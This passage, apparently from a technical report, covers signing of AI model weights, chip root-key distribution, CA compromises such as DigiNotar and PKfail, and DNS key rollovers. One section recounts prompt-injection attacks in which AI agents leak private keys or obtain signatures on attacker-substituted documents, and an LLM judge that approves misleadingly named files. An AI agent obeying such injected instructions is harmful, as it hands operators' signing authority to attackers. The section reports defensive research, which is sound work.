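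A lab can sign model weights through a build process instead of letting individuals sign from their own accounts. The process might sign only after the safety tests have finished and a named manager has approved the release. Anyone who can edit the process can then sign in practice, even if the company's rules give that authority only to the manager, so the lab has to guard the process's configuration as carefully as a signing key.

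Two-person rules reduce the danger from one dishonest or careless employee. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes two-party review as part of the highest level of SLSA, a framework that grades how well software producers protect their builds. A laboratory can require two people to approve changes to the build process, configure its hardware security module to need two access cards, or use threshold signing, in which any *k* of *n* key holders can together produce a signature. If two of three holders must sign, a thief cannot forge a signature with one stolen key, and the laboratory can still release a model when one holder is absent.

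Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these rules a laboratory applied, because many threshold schemes produce a signature that looks exactly like one from a single key. A regulator who wanted assurance that two people had approved a release would need to inspect the laboratory's procedures or ask for two separate signatures.

### Loaders that accept only signed weights

Rules about signing have little effect inside a company whose servers will run any file. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, widely used open-source software that runs models on clusters of servers. Before a model starts, a KServe component downloads its weights from storage. Under the proposal, this component would also verify the weights' hash or signature, and the model would start only if the check succeeded. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal in mid-2026.

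The check has to fail closed, meaning that the model does not start if the check cannot be completed. An attacker who controls the storage can delete a signature, so a loader that accepted unsigned files would offer no protection against this attacker. The same rule lets the attacker keep the service offline by deleting signatures, a risk Kliukovkin accepts as preferable to running unknown weights. The design also has a warning-only mode, which companies could use while they sign their existing models, but Kliukovkin cautions against mistaking it for protection.

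Old versions are harder to exclude. If Example Lab withdraws version 3 of a model because of a dangerous flaw, the lab's signature on it still verifies. An attacker could put the old files back into storage, and the loader would accept them. Kliukovkin therefore wants the policy to specify the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version. The proposal leaves open how a loader can learn that a version is out of date.

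The loader also checks the weights only once, before the model starts, so someone with sufficient access to the running server could change them afterwards. The check protects only the company that installs it, because a thief can run stolen weights on a loader that doesn't check.

A strict loader would create a lot of signing work in a research laboratory, because researchers produce many experimental versions of a model and each would need a signature before it could run. To reduce this work, the laboratory could sign experiments automatically with a separate research key, while customer-facing servers accepted only the release key.

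### AI agents that request signatures

AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by itself, will probably do some of this signing. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, report that agents already sign code changes, documents and software releases for their operators. The private keys are often stored in ordinary files that the agent can read. An attacker can exploit this by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will process. In early 2026, an e-mail with such instructions caused OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, to leak its private keys in under five minutes.

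A hardware security module would stop the agent from reading the key but not from requesting signatures. The module cannot distinguish a request the operator wanted from one an attacker planted in an e-mail. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy problem, in which an attacker uses a program's authority to do something the attacker may not do.

Sambrook and Sovio measured both effects with three language models that tend to follow injected instructions. In one set of trials, the key lay in a readable file, and the models revealed it in 8 of 36 attempts. With the key in a hardware module, no file existed to reveal. But when the module had no further protection, attackers still obtained a signature on the wrong document in 18 of 108 trials. (The main tests used a software imitation of a hardware module, and a real security chip also worked with the same code.)

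The remedy depends on whether the operator knows in advance what the agent should sign. If so, the operator registers the document's hash before the agent reads anything. The system then rejects any request to sign something else, and the agent cannot change the registered hash. In the trials with this protection, all 108 substitution attempts failed. If the operator cannot know the document in advance, the system asks a person to approve each request.

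Sambrook and Sovio also tested a second language model as a judge of whether each request matched the operator's intention. It caught crude substitutions but approved all 60 requests for a wrong file with a plausible name, such as "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" in place of "contract.txt". They therefore treat the judge as a filter that leaves people fewer obvious cases to review, and base their guarantee on the registered hash or the human approval.

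Sambrook and Sovio's method suits the release of a finished model well, though they did not test it on weights. The laboratory's managers could approve the hash of the manifest after the safety tests, and an agent could then upload the model and request a signature, which it could obtain only for that manifest. Nobody can know the hash for an experimental model until an agent has finished training it, so a person has to decide whether to approve each signature. A person who receives hundreds of these requests a day may start to approve them without looking, and Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that their design does not remove this risk.

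### A proposal to sign the whole life cycle

An OMS signature covers the files of a finished model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, presents such signatures as a foundation for tamper-proof records of how models were made. Sharif's *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (2026) proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to each answer a model gives.

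Sharif's text is an individual proposal, not a standard. He submitted it in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may send to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes Internet standards. It had an expiry date of 2 October 2026. Sharif labels it as intended for the standards track, but this does not imply IETF approval.

The chain has up to five links, and each statement after the first contains the hash of the one before it.

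1. The developer signs the root of a Merkle tree built from the training documents, as in the proposal for TSMC's chip archive. It can later prove that a particular document was included.
2. It signs the hash of the finished weights.
3. If someone quantises the model, a further statement links the hashes of the original and the quantised weights and lists the size of the rounding errors in each layer.
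4. When the model goes into service, a statement binds a new signing key to that installation. It includes the hash of the weights and an attestation from the hardware, for which Sharif gives an Nvidia H100 as an example.
5. The installation uses its key to sign each answer together with the hash of the user's request.

A customer could then check which model supposedly produced an answer, and an auditor could follow the chain back to the training data. The fourth link is especially relevant to controlling AI systems because it would connect a certified chip to a signed model in one record.

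Nvidia's attestation covers the chip's identity and firmware but does not include a hash of the weights in its memory, so it does not show which model is running. A provider could sign a statement about its best model, run a cheaper one on the same chip and sign the cheaper model's answers with the certified key. To rule this out, the verifier would also need an attestation of the software that loads the weights and controls the key.

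Other links also depend on the developer's honesty. The statement on training data has a field for whether the developer had licences for all of it, but a signature on "true" shows only who made the claim. Liu and Tsai find a gap in the third link too, because someone can make small, targeted changes to a quantised model and stay within error limits of this kind. The statement also identifies the quantisation program by its hash but does not describe the build environment, so a verifier on a different platform may be unable to repeat the process.

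Sharif proposes three levels of keys. A root key that lasts for years signs the keys for each family of models. Those keys last for months, and short-lived keys sign the models' answers. He concedes that an attacker who stole the root key could forge the whole chain, and recommends protecting it with a hardware security module and multi-person control, as certificate authorities do.

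## How verifiers come to trust a root key, and how that trust is withdrawn

Every certificate chain starts from a root key that the verifier already has, and no certificate can show that this key is genuine. A root certificate is signed with its own key, so anyone can make one in the name of a "World Chip Registry" within seconds, and its signature will verify. The genuine key has to reach the verifier by some other route, and whoever controls that route decides which certificates the verifier accepts. Withdrawing trust in a root key is difficult for a similar reason, since no higher key can revoke it.

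### Four routes to the verifier

A manufacturer can burn the hash of a root public key into a chip's fuses. At startup, the chip receives its firmware together with the full key, checks the key against the hash, and then uses the key to verify the firmware's signature. Whoever sets the fuses chooses the root key, usually for the life of the chip. Some chips have room for several hashes, so the root key can be replaced a few times.

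Intel's Boot Guard checks the startup firmware of PCs and servers using a root key whose hash is stored in the hardware. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a 2023 leak in which a ransomware gang released data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including four private Boot Guard keys that affected 116 MSI devices. Firmware released in 2025 still relied on leaked keys, because the hash in the hardware is so hard to change.

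Browsers and operating systems come with a list of root keys. Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google each decide which certificate authorities to include, and they can add or remove one in a software update. Users and company administrators can usually add roots to their machines too.

The RPKI, the certificate system for Internet addresses, uses a small text file called a trust anchor locator. *Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) Trust Anchor Locator* (Huston, Weiler and colleagues, 2019) specifies that the file contains a public key and one or more download addresses. The verifier downloads the current root certificate and confirms that it contains the same key. The root's operator can therefore update the rest of the certificate, such as the list of Internet addresses it covers, without sending every verifier a new file. An attacker who intercepts the download cannot substitute a false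 certificate, but can stop the verifier from learning of an update.

Verifiers choose which locator files to install, although RPKI software often comes with the regional registries' files. No revocation list covers a root certificate, so the operator withdraws it by removing it from the download address. A verifier can also stop trusting the root by deleting its locator file. This matters if someone has stolen the root key, because a thief who could also impersonate the download server might keep supplying certificates.

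The Update Framework, an open-source design for secure software updates, uses signed root metadata, a file that lists the valid keys and how many of them must sign a change. A new version is valid only if enough holders of both the old keys and the new keys have signed it, so the current key holders choose their successors. Each version also has a number and an expiry date, which stop an attacker from passing off an old list as current indefinitely. Sigstore distributes its keys this way.

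All four routes still need a trustworthy first delivery of the chip, the software or the file. For an important key, two officials could meet and compare its SHA-256 hash, which is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal. A regulator could also print the hash in an official gazette.

### An offline cluster, a regulator and two rival states

No public system distributes root keys for chip ownership. The table applies the four routes to three situations in which one might have to.

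| Route | Air-gapped cluster | Regulator | Two rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in the chip | Works without a connection, but a stolen key stays valid | Needs the manufacturer's help before production | The manufacturer's home state may be able to choose for both |
| List in software | Accepts withdrawn roots until staff carry in an update | Controls its inspectors' devices, but needs vendors' cooperation elsewhere | Each can keep its own list |
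| Locator file | Staff carry in the root certificate, and software checks its key | Can publish a file and require companies to install it | Each can install the other's file and restrict what it covers |
| Signed root metadata | Staff carry in each new version in order | Can hold one of the keys that approve changes | Both can hold keys, so neither can change the roots alone |

For the air-gapped cluster, the main problem is withdrawing trust in a root key. Removing a certificate from a website has no effect on a machine that never visits the site. An expiry date works offline as long as the operator cannot turn back the cluster's clock. If the root metadata expired after 90 days, the cluster would stop accepting a stolen root key within 90 days of its last update, but it would also reject the genuine key if the courier with the next update came late.

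When a regulator is the relying party, it can install its own root key on its inspectors' laptops and change it at any time. Making chips accept that key is much harder, particularly chips already sold with another key in their fuses.

If two rival states both relied on a list maintained by a company in one of them, that state's courts would have influence over the other's checks. Separate lists avoid this, but the two states could still disagree about who holds a chip.

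### One world root, regional roots and national roots

If the whole world used a single root key, every valid certificate chain would pass through the same register, so contradictory claims would be easier to find. The Internet's domain name system has used a single root key for its signatures since 2010. For chips, however, the operator of such a root could invalidate a whole country's ownership claims, and a thief with the key could certify anyone as the owner of any chip.

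Several roots would spread that power but could contradict one another. The root certificate, not the locator file, sets which addresses a root covers, and as Huston and colleagues warn, its issuer can claim any address. Since 2017 each of the five regional registries has claimed all Internet addresses in its root certificate, which keeps transfers between regions from invalidating other certificates. The containment rule therefore no longer prevents conflicts between the registries, so they have to avoid them by coordinating their records.

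Suppose two countries, X and Y, each run a root that covers chips 1 to 100,000. Northern Compute keeps chip 4711 in a data centre in Y, and X's root certifies the company as the chip's registered holder. Y then seizes the data centre, and Y's root certifies a state company, Harbour Cloud, as the holder. Both chains satisfy the containment rule. A verifier that accepts only X's root will conclude that Northern Compute holds the chip, and one that accepts only Y's root will conclude that Harbour Cloud does. A verifier that accepts both roots will get two valid but conflicting answers. Challenging the chip doesn't resolve the conflict, because the chip will prove its identity to either side.

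Huston and colleagues advise verifiers either to have great confidence in the roots they install or to create their own root and restrict the others beneath it. A cloud company in a third country could, for example, accept X's root only for chips located in X and Y's only for chips located in Y. It would then treat Harbour Cloud as the holder of chip 4711. The software would return a single answer only because the company had taken a position on the seizure when it wrote the rule.

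National roots could also certify one another. A verifier in X would start from X's root, follow a certificate that X had issued for Y's root, and continue to a chip in Y. X could limit that certificate to chips it recognised as Y's and revoke it if relations broke down. X would also need to limit the length of the chain, because otherwise its verifiers would accept certificates from any third country whose root Y certified.

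If thirty countries all certified one another directly, they would need 870 certificates (30 × 29). With a shared "bridge" CA they would need only 60, because each country would certify the bridge and the bridge would certify each country. The US government uses such a bridge to connect the certificate systems of its agencies and outside partners. A bridge between rival states would concentrate power again, though each state could leave by revoking the one certificate it issued to the bridge.

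### DigiNotar: a trusted authority that intruders took over

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) presents the findings of the security company Fox-IT, which investigated the 2011 attack on DigiNotar. An intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the network of the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531 fraudulent certificates but could not rule out others.

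DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, and staff needed smartcards to activate them. But some CA servers signed revocation lists automatically, which required an active key. Anyone who controlled such a server could use the key without extracting it.

On 19 July a routine check found certificates that did not match DigiNotar's records. The company revoked the ones it found over the following days. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticised DigiNotar for not immediately telling customers or the authorities. The company had also missed a certificate for Google's domains, which attackers used to impersonate Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected Internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The attack became public on 28 August, when a customer of an Iranian Internet provider posted a warning he had received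 from the Chrome browser. The certificate had passed the ordinary chain check but failed Chrome's additional check for Google's own sites.

Revoking the known fraudulent certificates was not enough. The intruder had compromised all eight CA servers, and the logs that might have revealed further fraudulent certificates were stored on the same machines and showed signs of tampering. The CA software might also have been able to produce false certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Nobody could reliably separate good certificates from bad, so verifiers had to stop trusting the authority altogether.

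The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that had not yet acted followed. *DigiNotar (2011)*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), lists Microsoft, Google and Mozilla among the companies that rejected all of DigiNotar's certificates. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

Lawful users took longer to move away from DigiNotar. Its government certificates were not revoked until 28 September. Most of the rest were revoked on 1 November, but a system used by the Dutch tax administration was exempt. A chip registry would face the same conflict after an attack, because removing its root would stop the thief but also leave every lawful holder without a valid certificate.

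### PKfail: a test key in finished products

In the second failure, the wrong root key was present from the start. Secure Boot makes a computer check signatures on the software that starts its operating system. Its root is the Platform Key, which controls the lists of accepted and forbidden software. American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to many computer makers, generated a test key for its customers to replace. Although such keys were labelled "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP", many products went on sale with them.

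*PKfail*, a July 2024 report by the firmware security company Binarly, described the problem. Binarly had found the private half of one test key in a public code repository, in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone who guessed the password could make the affected machines accept malicious startup software.

Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found:

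- untrusted Platform Keys in more than 10% of all images, and in 8% of those from the most recent four years
- almost 900 affected device models
- 22 different untrusted keys
- affected firmware released from May 2012 to June 2024

Users later uploaded 10,095 images to Binarly's testing site, and 791 (7.8%) contained an untrusted key, according to the LABScon conference slides *PKfail* (2024). These users chose to take part, so their devices are not a representative sample, but the share is close to Binarly's own figure.

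Withdrawal was slower than for DigiNotar because there was no equivalent of a browser maker to remove the test key from everyone's list at once. Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* calls for a new Platform Key on every affected device. It also says that owners must assume the device is compromised and check its lists of accepted and forbidden software. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, recommends installing the vendor's latest firmware and links to a tool that replaces the key. A Platform Key can at least be changed, unlike a hash in fuses. New products improved quickly, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected device released that year.

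They also found that the official list of forbidden software on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body for this firmware, lacked entries that were in Microsoft's official copy. Computer makers that used the Forum's copy left their devices open to a publicly known attack for more than six months. Having several roots or lists can therefore make a withdrawal less effective if their maintainers don't coordinate.

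Having many keys limits the damage from each leak. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and 6 in Acer's. A leaked key would affect a smaller share of Lenovo's devices than of Acer's, but Lenovo has far more keys to guard.

Inspectors of a cluster would need to check which root key each machine accepts, since a machine would show "Secure Boot enabled" even with a test key. Binarly found a "DO NOT TRUST" key in the firmware of the remote-management controller on some Supermicro servers. Supermicro rejected the finding because the key had not leaked and, it argued, was protected similarly to a production key. Matrosov and Pagani dispute the second point, and they found the key still in use when they looked again months later.

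### What certificate transparency added

After the DigiNotar attack, Google engineers developed certificate transparency to prevent CAs from issuing usable website certificates in secret. The CA submits each new certificate to public transparency logs like Sigstore's. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and the CA attaches these promises to the certificate. Chrome and Safari have required them for new certificates since 2018.

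With such a system in 2011, Google could have searched the logs for its own domains and found the fraudulent certificate soon after it was issued. The logs also provide dates that don't depend on the CA's word. When Chrome stopped trusting the CA Entrust in 2024, it rejected only certificates first logged after 11 November. Browsers could not have done this safely with DigiNotar, because the intruder could have backdated certificates.

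Certificate transparency makes a false certificate visible but does not stop a CA from signing it. The attack can continue until someone notices and browsers reject the certificate. As with Sigstore, a company that never searches the logs may never find out, and whoever runs a log could still attempt a "mirror world" attack. Chrome also exempts roots that users or administrators add, so an employer or government that gets its own root onto a machine can avoid the logs.

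A public log of chip certificates would have exposed the two certificates for chip 4711, and Northern Compute could have objected as soon as Harbour Cloud's appeared. The log would not have shown which certificate was correct. It also would not reveal a test key like the ones in PKfail, because computer makers put those keys straight into their firmware without asking a CA for a certificate.

### Hidden roots in a rival's chips

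A state that buys AI chips from a rival's manufacturer also cannot be sure which root keys the chips accept. The designer could declare one key and add a small circuit that also accepts firmware signed with a second, secret key. Ordinary tests would not find the circuit, because the chip would accept firmware signed with the declared key and reject the testers' forgeries, and the testers could not sign anything with the secret key. The designer could later use that key to install firmware that reported false measurements.

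The declared key is also a concern. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip's designer normally has the authority to sign its firmware updates, so the other side would need a secure way to revoke the designer's key. Even with an open-source root of trust, inspectors would have to confirm that it controlled the rest of the chip and was not a decoy.

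Inspectors could examine the hardware by delayering some of the chips, which destroys them. They would remove each chip's layers one by one, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the declared design. They would also have to search that design for backdoors. Baker and colleagues list automatically matching a scanned chip to its design among the remaining research problems.

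*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that even a perfect comparison would leave doubt, because nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors can therefore only check a sample. If a manufacturer had altered 1% of 10,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If it had altered only one chip, the chance would be 3%. So sampling is useful against cheating that requires many altered chips, but not where one altered chip could give an outsider access to a whole cluster.

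Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by stripping several copies of a chip at the same time, each to a different layer. The combined picture would match a real chip only if the copies were alike, which is part of what the inspectors want to establish.

Inspecting the code is easier than inspecting the hardware. Both states could read the firmware's source code, see which root keys it accepts, compile it and agree on the hash that a compliant chip should report. Baker and colleagues propose that, if the firmware's owner wants to keep some code secret, the two sides jointly simulate a compliant startup on protected hardware and record the resulting measurements. But firmware takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware could report the agreed hash. Ruling this out may require inspecting the hardware too, by scanning the memory that holds the first startup code.

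Manufacturing the chips under joint supervision would provide stronger evidence than inspecting them afterwards. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance, because supervision could reveal the trade secrets of firms such as TSMC and Nvidia. They also describe a way to rely less on the AI chips, in which the two states would seal the chips in enclosures and monitor them with separate, simpler devices. These devices could use older chip designs, which have a single layer and larger features and can be imaged reliably. Teams from both states could build the devices together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification.

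Each side could then check the root key in the monitoring device, even if it could not check every key in the AI chips. A hidden key in one of those chips would be harder to exploit, because new firmware would have to pass through the monitored connections. The enclosure would not stop malicious firmware already in the chip when the inspectors sealed the chip inside.

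## Replacing keys on schedule and after a theft

Every root key must eventually be replaced. The longer a key stays in use, the more time attackers have to break or steal it, and the hardware that protects it ages too. In a planned replacement, called a key rollover, the old key is still secure, so the owner can use it to sign a statement authenticating the new one. After a theft, that signature no longer proves the new key is the owner's, because the thief can sign with the old key too.

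The best-documented key rollovers are in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Internet providers and companies run servers called resolvers, which look up names for their users. A security extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers, in a chain from the DNS root key down to the individual domain. A validating resolver checks these signatures and returns an error if the check fails.

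### How the old key introduces the new one

RFC 5011, an Internet standard from 2007, describes how verifiers can adopt a new root key without anyone reconfiguring them. The dates below are for the latest DNS root key rollover and come from slides presented at DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators.

1. The operator adds the new public key to the published set of root keys, and the old key signs the whole set (11 January 2025).
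2. A verifier that finds the new key in a validly signed set starts a 30-day timer. It keeps fetching the set, and if it receives a valid one without the new key, it cancels the timer.
3. After 30 days, the verifier adds the new key to its trust anchors the next time it sees the key in a valid set (from 10 February 2025). It now accepts both keys.
4. The new key takes over the signing. The old one stays in the set but no longer signs it (11 October 2026).
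5. The operator marks the old key as revoked and signs the set with it one last time, which shows that the revocation comes from someone with the private key. Verifiers that see this stop accepting the old key permanently (due on 11 January 2027).

The verifier therefore has to see the new key in at least two valid sets, as Huston explains in *Rolling the Root Key* (2026). The wait protects against a brief theft or intrusion. An attacker could sign a set containing a false successor, but one genuine set would reset the timer. The attacker would have to control what the verifier received for more than a month, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out.

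The method requires the verifier to store state between key changes. Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warns that a resolver may miss the DNS root key change if it loses this state during a migration or an update. The RPKI, the certificate system for Internet addresses, has had a similar procedure for its root keys since 2024, also with a 30-day wait. A chip registry could copy either procedure.

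### The DNS root rollovers of 2018 and 2026

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the Internet's names, first planned to replace the root key in October 2017. Some resolvers report to the root's servers which root keys they accept. In the months before the change, these reports made little sense. Wessels, of the registry company Verisign, and Arends, of ICANN, recall that some resolvers reported keys the root had never used (Wessels and Arends, 2026). Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address.

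ICANN postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software makers and operators who had missed the new key. The rollover went ahead on 11 October 2018. Resolvers may keep a copy of the root's key set for 48 hours, so the old signature disappeared over two days, as Huston reported in *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (2018). ICANN found only a few problems, and none was a sign of a failure serious enough to reverse the change.

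ICANN planned to replace the root key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies where people meet to use it. ICANN generated a new key in 2023 but had to retire it, because support for the hardware security modules had ended and the key would have stayed in use longer than they did. It published the next key, KSK-2024, 21 months before that key replaced the one then in use.

Resolvers' self-reports show that adoption of the new root key jumped 30 days after its publication, as expected under RFC 5011, and passed 95% after about 500 days. About 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still had the original root key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. Huston suspects that software updates still include it.

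These reports count resolvers, and one resolver may serve a single laptop or millions of customers. To count users, Huston relies on online advertisements placed by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. The advertisements make the viewer's browser look up specially constructed names. One name resolves only if the resolver accepts KSK-2024, and another only if it doesn't. If the browser tries to load a page from the first name but not from the second, the user's resolver has the key.

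In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users behind validating resolvers appeared to have the new key. Huston thought this improbable and examined the test method. A resolver signals "no" by returning a general error, and the user's computer may then query another resolver, which may not support the test. When he added another name to make the result more accurate, the share fell from 17% to 12%, probably, he thought, because more browsers were failing to finish the longer test.

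No major disruption from the changeover on 11 October 2026 became public in the first days, according to Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, but there were isolated failures. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, so e-mails went undelivered. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. ICANN (2026) had warned in May about old software and manually configured keys. Four days after the changeover, ICANN declared it complete but was still assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026).

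### The failed rollover of .al

A key rollover should be easier for a domain below the root, because the level above can be used to authenticate the new key. The root contains a hash of each signed top-level domain's key, such as the key for Albania's .al. To replace a key, the operator normally publishes the new key alongside the old one and has the root updated with the new hash. The operator removes the old key only after resolvers' stored copies have expired.

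On 3 July 2026 the Albanian communications authority, AKEP, removed the old key at once. Cloudflare, which operates a large public resolver, gives this sequence (times are in UTC):

- **14:15:** AKEP published a new key and stopped publishing the old one. The root still had the old key's fingerprint, so validation failed. The errors increased over the next three hours as stored copies expired.
- **17:00:** AKEP removed the new key without restoring the old one. The domain now had no key at all, and validation continued to fail.
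- **17:15:** Cloudflare told its resolver to treat .al as unsigned. Its users could reach Albanian sites again, but without protection against forged answers.
- **19:15:** AKEP had the fingerprint removed from the root. Other validating resolvers no longer expected signatures, so .al worked for them too.

Cloudflare lifted its exception the next day. The .al domain was still unsigned when the company published its account, so the attempt to renew a key had left Albania's government sites, banks and media without DNSSEC. Cloudflare had tried to contact the operator during the outage, but the operator's contact addresses were also under .al.

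Restoring the old key would have repaired the chain, because the root's fingerprint still matched that key. The German registry, DENIC, had recovered this way from a similar failure two months earlier. It published wrongly signed data for .de at about 19:30 on 5 May, and a partial repair didn't work. Resolution was fully back at 01:15, after DENIC returned to its previous signing key, according to Patch Day Alert's *The .de outage was a TLD postmortem, not a patch you missed*.

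### Fail-closed and fail-open

Microsoft faced a rollover on far more machines the same summer. Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a computer, relies on Microsoft certificates from 2011 that are stored in the firmware of most Windows PCs. These certificates began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft has issued replacements dated 2023, but not every machine has received them.

A PC without the new certificates starts as before, because its firmware doesn't enforce the expiry date. Microsoft says it will still get ordinary Windows updates, but it can no longer receive new protections for the startup process, including additions to the list of forbidden software. If Microsoft revokes a vulnerable startup program in 2027, this PC will still accept it.

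A system fails closed if it stops when a check cannot succeed, and fails open if it continues. Validating resolvers fail closed, so AKEP's mistake made a country's websites unreachable, and people noticed within hours. Secure Boot fails open when its certificates expire, so the owner of an outdated PC may never notice a problem. Fail-open systems are more convenient, but neglected machines accumulate, and attackers can look for them.

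Operators of a fail-closed system may turn off its checks if an outage becomes severe enough. Cloudflare suspended validation for both .de and .al, judging this acceptable because each failure was public, confirmed and affected every validating resolver equally. An attacker who could cause such a failure might therefore get the checks switched off. During the .al outage, Cloudflare's resolver for the first time attached a code to each answer so that users could find out that validation was suspended.

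### A chip that misses the changeover

No public registry of AI chips has root keys to replace, so we can only infer from these cases how a chip would fare. Suppose a registry announces a new root key on day 0 and switches to it on day 90, with the 30-day wait from RFC 5011. A chip receives the announcement and starts its timer, but goes into storage on day 10. When its owner switches it on again on day 130, the registry is signing everything with the new key. The chip has a copy of that key but rejects every message, because it never received a second announcement signed with the old key.

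If *D* is the longest time that a chip may spend offline and *W* is the waiting period, the announcement has to run for at least

*T* ≥ *D* + *W*

plus a small margin for the interval between checks. With a 30-day wait, an announcement of 90 days is long enough only for chips that are offline for up to 60 days. An absence of 120 days would require an announcement of at least 150. The DNS root's 21 months, or 638 days, left room for an absence of about 600 days.

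The registry could also keep the old announcements available permanently. A returning chip would fetch each handover in order and check it with the key it already had, until it reached the current root. The Update Framework, the software-update system described earlier, does this. The method is safe only while the old keys remain secret. If someone stole the old root key while the chip was in storage, the thief could sign a handover to a false root, and the chip would accept it.

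The registry would also have to decide what the chip does in the meantime. If the chip shut down, a lawful owner who had only left it in a warehouse could not use it. If it kept working, a smuggler could keep it offline to avoid later revocations. As a compromise, the chip could keep computing but not obtain a current certificate, so a cloud company or an inspector would see that it lacked one and could ask why. The chip may have no reliable measure of how long it has been offline, because its clock may stop without power or take its time from a server that the operator controls.

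### Device keys that nobody can replace

Nobody can replace a device key that the manufacturer has burned into a chip's fuses, but the key's certificate can change. If the manufacturer replaces its CA, the new CA can sign a new certificate for the same public key, even if the chip is switched off. The verifier can download the certificate from the manufacturer.

The same approach works after someone steals the CA's key, if the manufacturer has a reliable list from before the theft of the public keys in its real chips. Without that list, the manufacturer could not tell a genuine device key from one that the thief had generated and certified. The proposed commitment to TSMC's production records would protect the list if the records included the public keys.

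It is harder to recover when someone extracts the key from a single chip. The manufacturer has to revoke that chip's certificate, and the genuine chip can then no longer prove its identity. Its owner may have done nothing wrong, for instance if a previous tenant of the data centre extracted the key. Either the registry would have to identify the chip another way, perhaps with an inspector's seal or a hardware fingerprint, or the owner would have to replace the chip.

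Some processors, including AMD's server processors, reduce this danger by deriving their attestation key from a secret in the hardware and the firmware version. When AMD fixes a flaw in the firmware, the new version produces a new key, so a key that leaked through the old version cannot pass as one from an updated processor. However, an attacker who has extracted the hardware secret can still calculate all the keys.

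### Signatures that outlive their certificates

Model weights may stay in use long after the certificate for their signing key has expired. If Example Lab signs a model on 10 May 2026 with a one-year certificate, a hospital that checks the files in 2031 will find that the certificate expired four years earlier. Rejecting the files would make every signature useless after a year. But if the hospital ignored the expiry date, anyone who stole the old key in 2030 could sign altered weights and date them 2026.

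A trusted timestamp resolves this. The lab sends a hash of its signature to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the result and returns it. The authority never sees the weights. In 2031 the hospital checks the authority's signature, reads the date, and confirms that the lab's certificate was valid on that day. A signature made with the same key in 2030 could not get a 2026 timestamp unless the authority cooperated in the fraud. Using two unconnected authorities makes such fraud less likely. Sigstore's log entries serve the same purpose.

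The lab should also obtain a new timestamp that covers the old one before the timestamping authority's certificate expires or its signature scheme becomes weak. If the lab misses this deadline, it cannot fully fix the problem later, because someone might have forged the old timestamp by then.

Timestamps also determine how many signatures remain valid after a theft. If the lab discovers on 1 September that an intruder has had its key since 15 June, it can revoke the certificate with effect from 15 June. The signature from May remains valid, but a forgery timestamped in August fails verification. So does the signature on a genuine release from July, which the lab has to sign again with a new key. When investigators cannot establish the date of the intrusion, the lab has to choose an early one and sign more of its models again.

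### When the thief can name a successor

Anyone who steals a root key can sign a valid handover to a new key, just as the owner can. The 30-day wait gives the owner time to publish a revocation signed with the stolen key, and verifiers that receive it stop accepting that key. If a verifier had no other root key, someone must deliver a new one in the same way as the original.

To recover without such a delivery, the owner needs something that the thief did not steal, such as a standby key that verifiers already accept and that the owner keeps elsewhere. The DNS root has had a standby key since February 2025, when resolvers began to accept both keys, and ICANN could have brought the rollover forward in an emergency. The root will lose this spare in January 2027, when ICANN revokes the old key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the creation of the next key for 30 April 2027, and resolvers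 will need at least 30 days after its publication to adopt it.

Alternatively, the owner can commit to the next key in advance without publishing it. The current root certificate contains the value

*c* = *H*(*pk*₂)

where *pk*₂ is the next public key and *H* is a hash function. A verifier accepts a key *pk*′ as the successor only if *H*(*pk*′) = *c* and the matching private key has signed the handover. A thief who has only the current private key cannot name a key of their own, because they would have to find another public key with the same hash. A chip returning from storage could use the same test to reject a false handover.

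An X.509 extension for committing to the next key by hash has existed since 2019, and the vLEI system uses the same method. However, if the owner loses the next private key, verifiers will accept no other successor. A thief can also keep misusing the current key until verifiers receive the handover.

A threshold rule requires several of the old key holders to approve a new root key. This helps in a similar way as long as the thief has too few keys to meet the threshold. The holders must keep their keys in separate places, since one intrusion could otherwise expose them all.

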